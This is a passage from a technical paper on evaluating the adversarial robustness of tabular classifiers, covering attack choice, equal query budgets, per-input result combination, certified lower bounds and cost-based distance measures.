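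| Tree ensemble with non-linear constraints | genetic search (MOEVA) | can follow rules that the solver cannot express |
| Neural network | projected gradient descent with several step sizes and starting points | follows the slope, but a badly chosen step size weakens it |

When constraints link the features of a naive Bayes model, sorting gives only a lower bound on the number of features an attacker must change, because constraints can only remove the attacker's options. If sorting gives a minimum of three, the attacker can't change the prediction with a valid record that alters only two features.

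For trees, this differs from the advice of Rajhans and Khawarey, who recommend Square Attack as the main test. Square Attack is a reasonable choice for an evaluator who sees only the model's scores, but an evaluator with access to the trees can use the stronger leaf-tuple attack.

Evaluators should also run the same score-based attack on every model, with the same number of queries. Rajhans and Khawarey instead gave ZOO up to 11 times as many queries as Square Attack. They also ran no score-based attacks on their neural network because they considered gradient-based attacks strictly stronger. Zaro's intrusion detectors are a counterexample, since a score-based search fooled the transformer far more often than projected gradient descent did. For naive Bayes, the score-based attack can reveal a bug in the evaluator's code by finding a smaller change than the supposed exact minimum.

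Next, the evaluator saves every successful adversarial record and tries it on all the other models. This takes little computation and can expose a weak direct attack, as it did for the random forest on credit data.

The evaluator then checks that accuracy never rises with the budget, since a rise means the search is failing. Such a rise occurred when He and colleagues repeated the fast gradient sign step against a transformer network. The attack's success rate fell from about 35% to almost zero at the largest budget on breast cancer data, and from 100% to about 40% on a particle-physics dataset. Both drops disappeared when they reduced the step size from 0.2 to 0.05 and doubled the number of steps to 20.

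Once the search works, the evaluator can count any success at a small budget as a success at all larger ones, but doing this earlier would hide the warning.

An evaluator can then use an exact solver to estimate how many vulnerable inputs the attacks missed. The solver only needs to check inputs that survived the attacks, since the others are already known to be vulnerable. Suppose a model classifies 1,000 inputs correctly and the attacks fool it on 600. The evaluator picks 50 of the 400 survivors at random, and the solver finds adversarial changes for 10 of them. About a fifth of all survivors are then probably vulnerable, which lowers the estimated robust accuracy from 40% to 32%. With only 50 inputs sampled, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 27% to 36%.

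Finally, the evaluator reports the share of inputs with a certificate as a lower bound on robust accuracy, and the share that survived every attack as an upper bound. For naive Bayes, the sorted minimum provides the certificate. ART has the clique method for trees and several certification methods for neural networks. A certificate that ignores feature constraints remains valid when they apply, because they only limit the attacker further. Attacks have to respect the constraints, because an altered record that breaks one doesn't count.

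### Combining the results for each input

An attacker needs only one attack to work, so an input is robust only if every attack on it fails. Suppose a model classifies five inputs correctly and then faces two direct attacks and one transferred attack:

| Input | First attack | Second attack | Transferred attack | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | fooled | correct | correct | no |
| 2 | fooled | fooled | correct | no |
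| 3 | correct | fooled | correct | no |
| 4 | correct | correct | fooled | no |
| 5 | correct | correct | correct | yes |
| Robust accuracy | 60% | 60% | 80% | at least 20% |

The model classifies only input 5 correctly under all three attacks, so robust accuracy is at most 20%. The certificate shows that no other attack can fool the model on that input, so the figure is exactly 20%. Without the certificate, it could still be zero.

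In general, let $s_{ia}$ be 1 if the model still classifies input $i$ correctly under attack $a$, and 0 if it does not. Let $c_i$ be 1 if input $i$ has a certificate for its correct label. Then, for $n$ inputs,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i \;\le\; \text{robust accuracy} \;\le\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min_a s_{ia}.$$

Inputs that the model gets wrong without an attack have $s_{ia} = 0$ throughout.

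Rajhans and Khawarey recommend reporting the strongest single attack's result as the headline figure. In this example that would be 60%, three times the true value. Averaging the three attacks gives 67%, which is further off, and adding a useless attack would raise the average again.

Readers cannot make this correction from published totals. Robust accuracy could be as high as 60% if the three attacks fooled the model on overlapping inputs, but it would be zero if the inputs never overlapped. A suite therefore has to save the result of each attack on each input. It should also save the altered records so that other researchers can try them on new models.

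The calculation assumes that a model always returns the same output for the same input. If a defence picks its classifiers at random, a single success doesn't show that an attack works reliably. The evaluator should submit each altered record many times and report how often the attack succeeds.

### Objections to comparing model families

Under this protocol, the attack on naive Bayes is exact, the attack on trees is nearly exact, and the attack on large neural networks is a search that may miss many adversarial examples. A ranking could therefore reflect the attacks more than the models. But using one attack for all of them would not make the test fair, because the same attack can be strong against one model family and weak against another, as ZOO was against XGBoost.

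The best reply is to compare ranges. If one model's certified accuracy is higher than another's accuracy under attack, the first is more robust, however weak the attacks were. In Zaro's comparison of intrusion detectors, the trees' certified accuracy was higher than the networks' accuracy under attack, so the trees were more robust. If the ranges overlap, as with 30–36% for a tree ensemble and 0–40% for a network, the evaluator should not rank the two models.

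This standard can make it hard to show that a network is more robust than a tree ensemble, because the evaluator needs a certificate for the network, and a large network may not have a useful one. Results from attacks given equal numbers of queries are still worth reporting separately, since they show what an outsider with limited access could do.

Another objection is that a shared budget is misleading when features differ in type, because distances depend on how the developer scaled the numbers and encoded the categories. The six earlier studies compared by He et al. handled categories in four ways: dropping them, numbering them, giving each its own column, or converting the continuous features to categories too.

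He and colleagues suggest Gower's distance, which scores the change in each feature from 0 to 1 and averages the scores. A continuous feature's score is its change divided by its range, and a categorical feature scores 1 if it changes and 0 otherwise. For a payment with ten features, raising the amount by a tenth of its range and switching to another device gives a distance of $(0.1 + 1)/10 = 0.11$, regardless of how the developer encoded the device.

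This removes the dependence on encoding, but changing the device still counts as much as moving the amount across its whole range. In the fraud data of Kireev and colleagues, an attacker can change the device for 10 cents. Costs like these are a better basis for a shared budget because they do not depend on the model. They are often rough estimates, so the evaluator should repeat the test with the costs halved and doubled. If the ranking changes, the data do not support a general claim about which model is more robust.

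The protocol runs the exact solver only on a sample of inputs on which the faster attacks failed, which should keep it practical for a routine benchmark. The solver averaged 68 minutes per input on the particle-physics task. At that rate, 50 inputs would take about 57 hours on one machine, or six hours on ten, since each input is a separate problem. The solver is much faster on many other models.

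Some runs will still reach the time limit. The evaluator should count those inputs as undecided rather than drop them, because inputs that are hard for the solver may differ from the rest. If the solver finishes 40 of 50 inputs and finds adversarial changes for 10, between 10 and 20 of the 50 are vulnerable. In the earlier example with 400 survivors, this puts the estimated robust accuracy between 24% and 32%, before allowing for sampling error. This range is still more informative than the 40% from the attacks alone.
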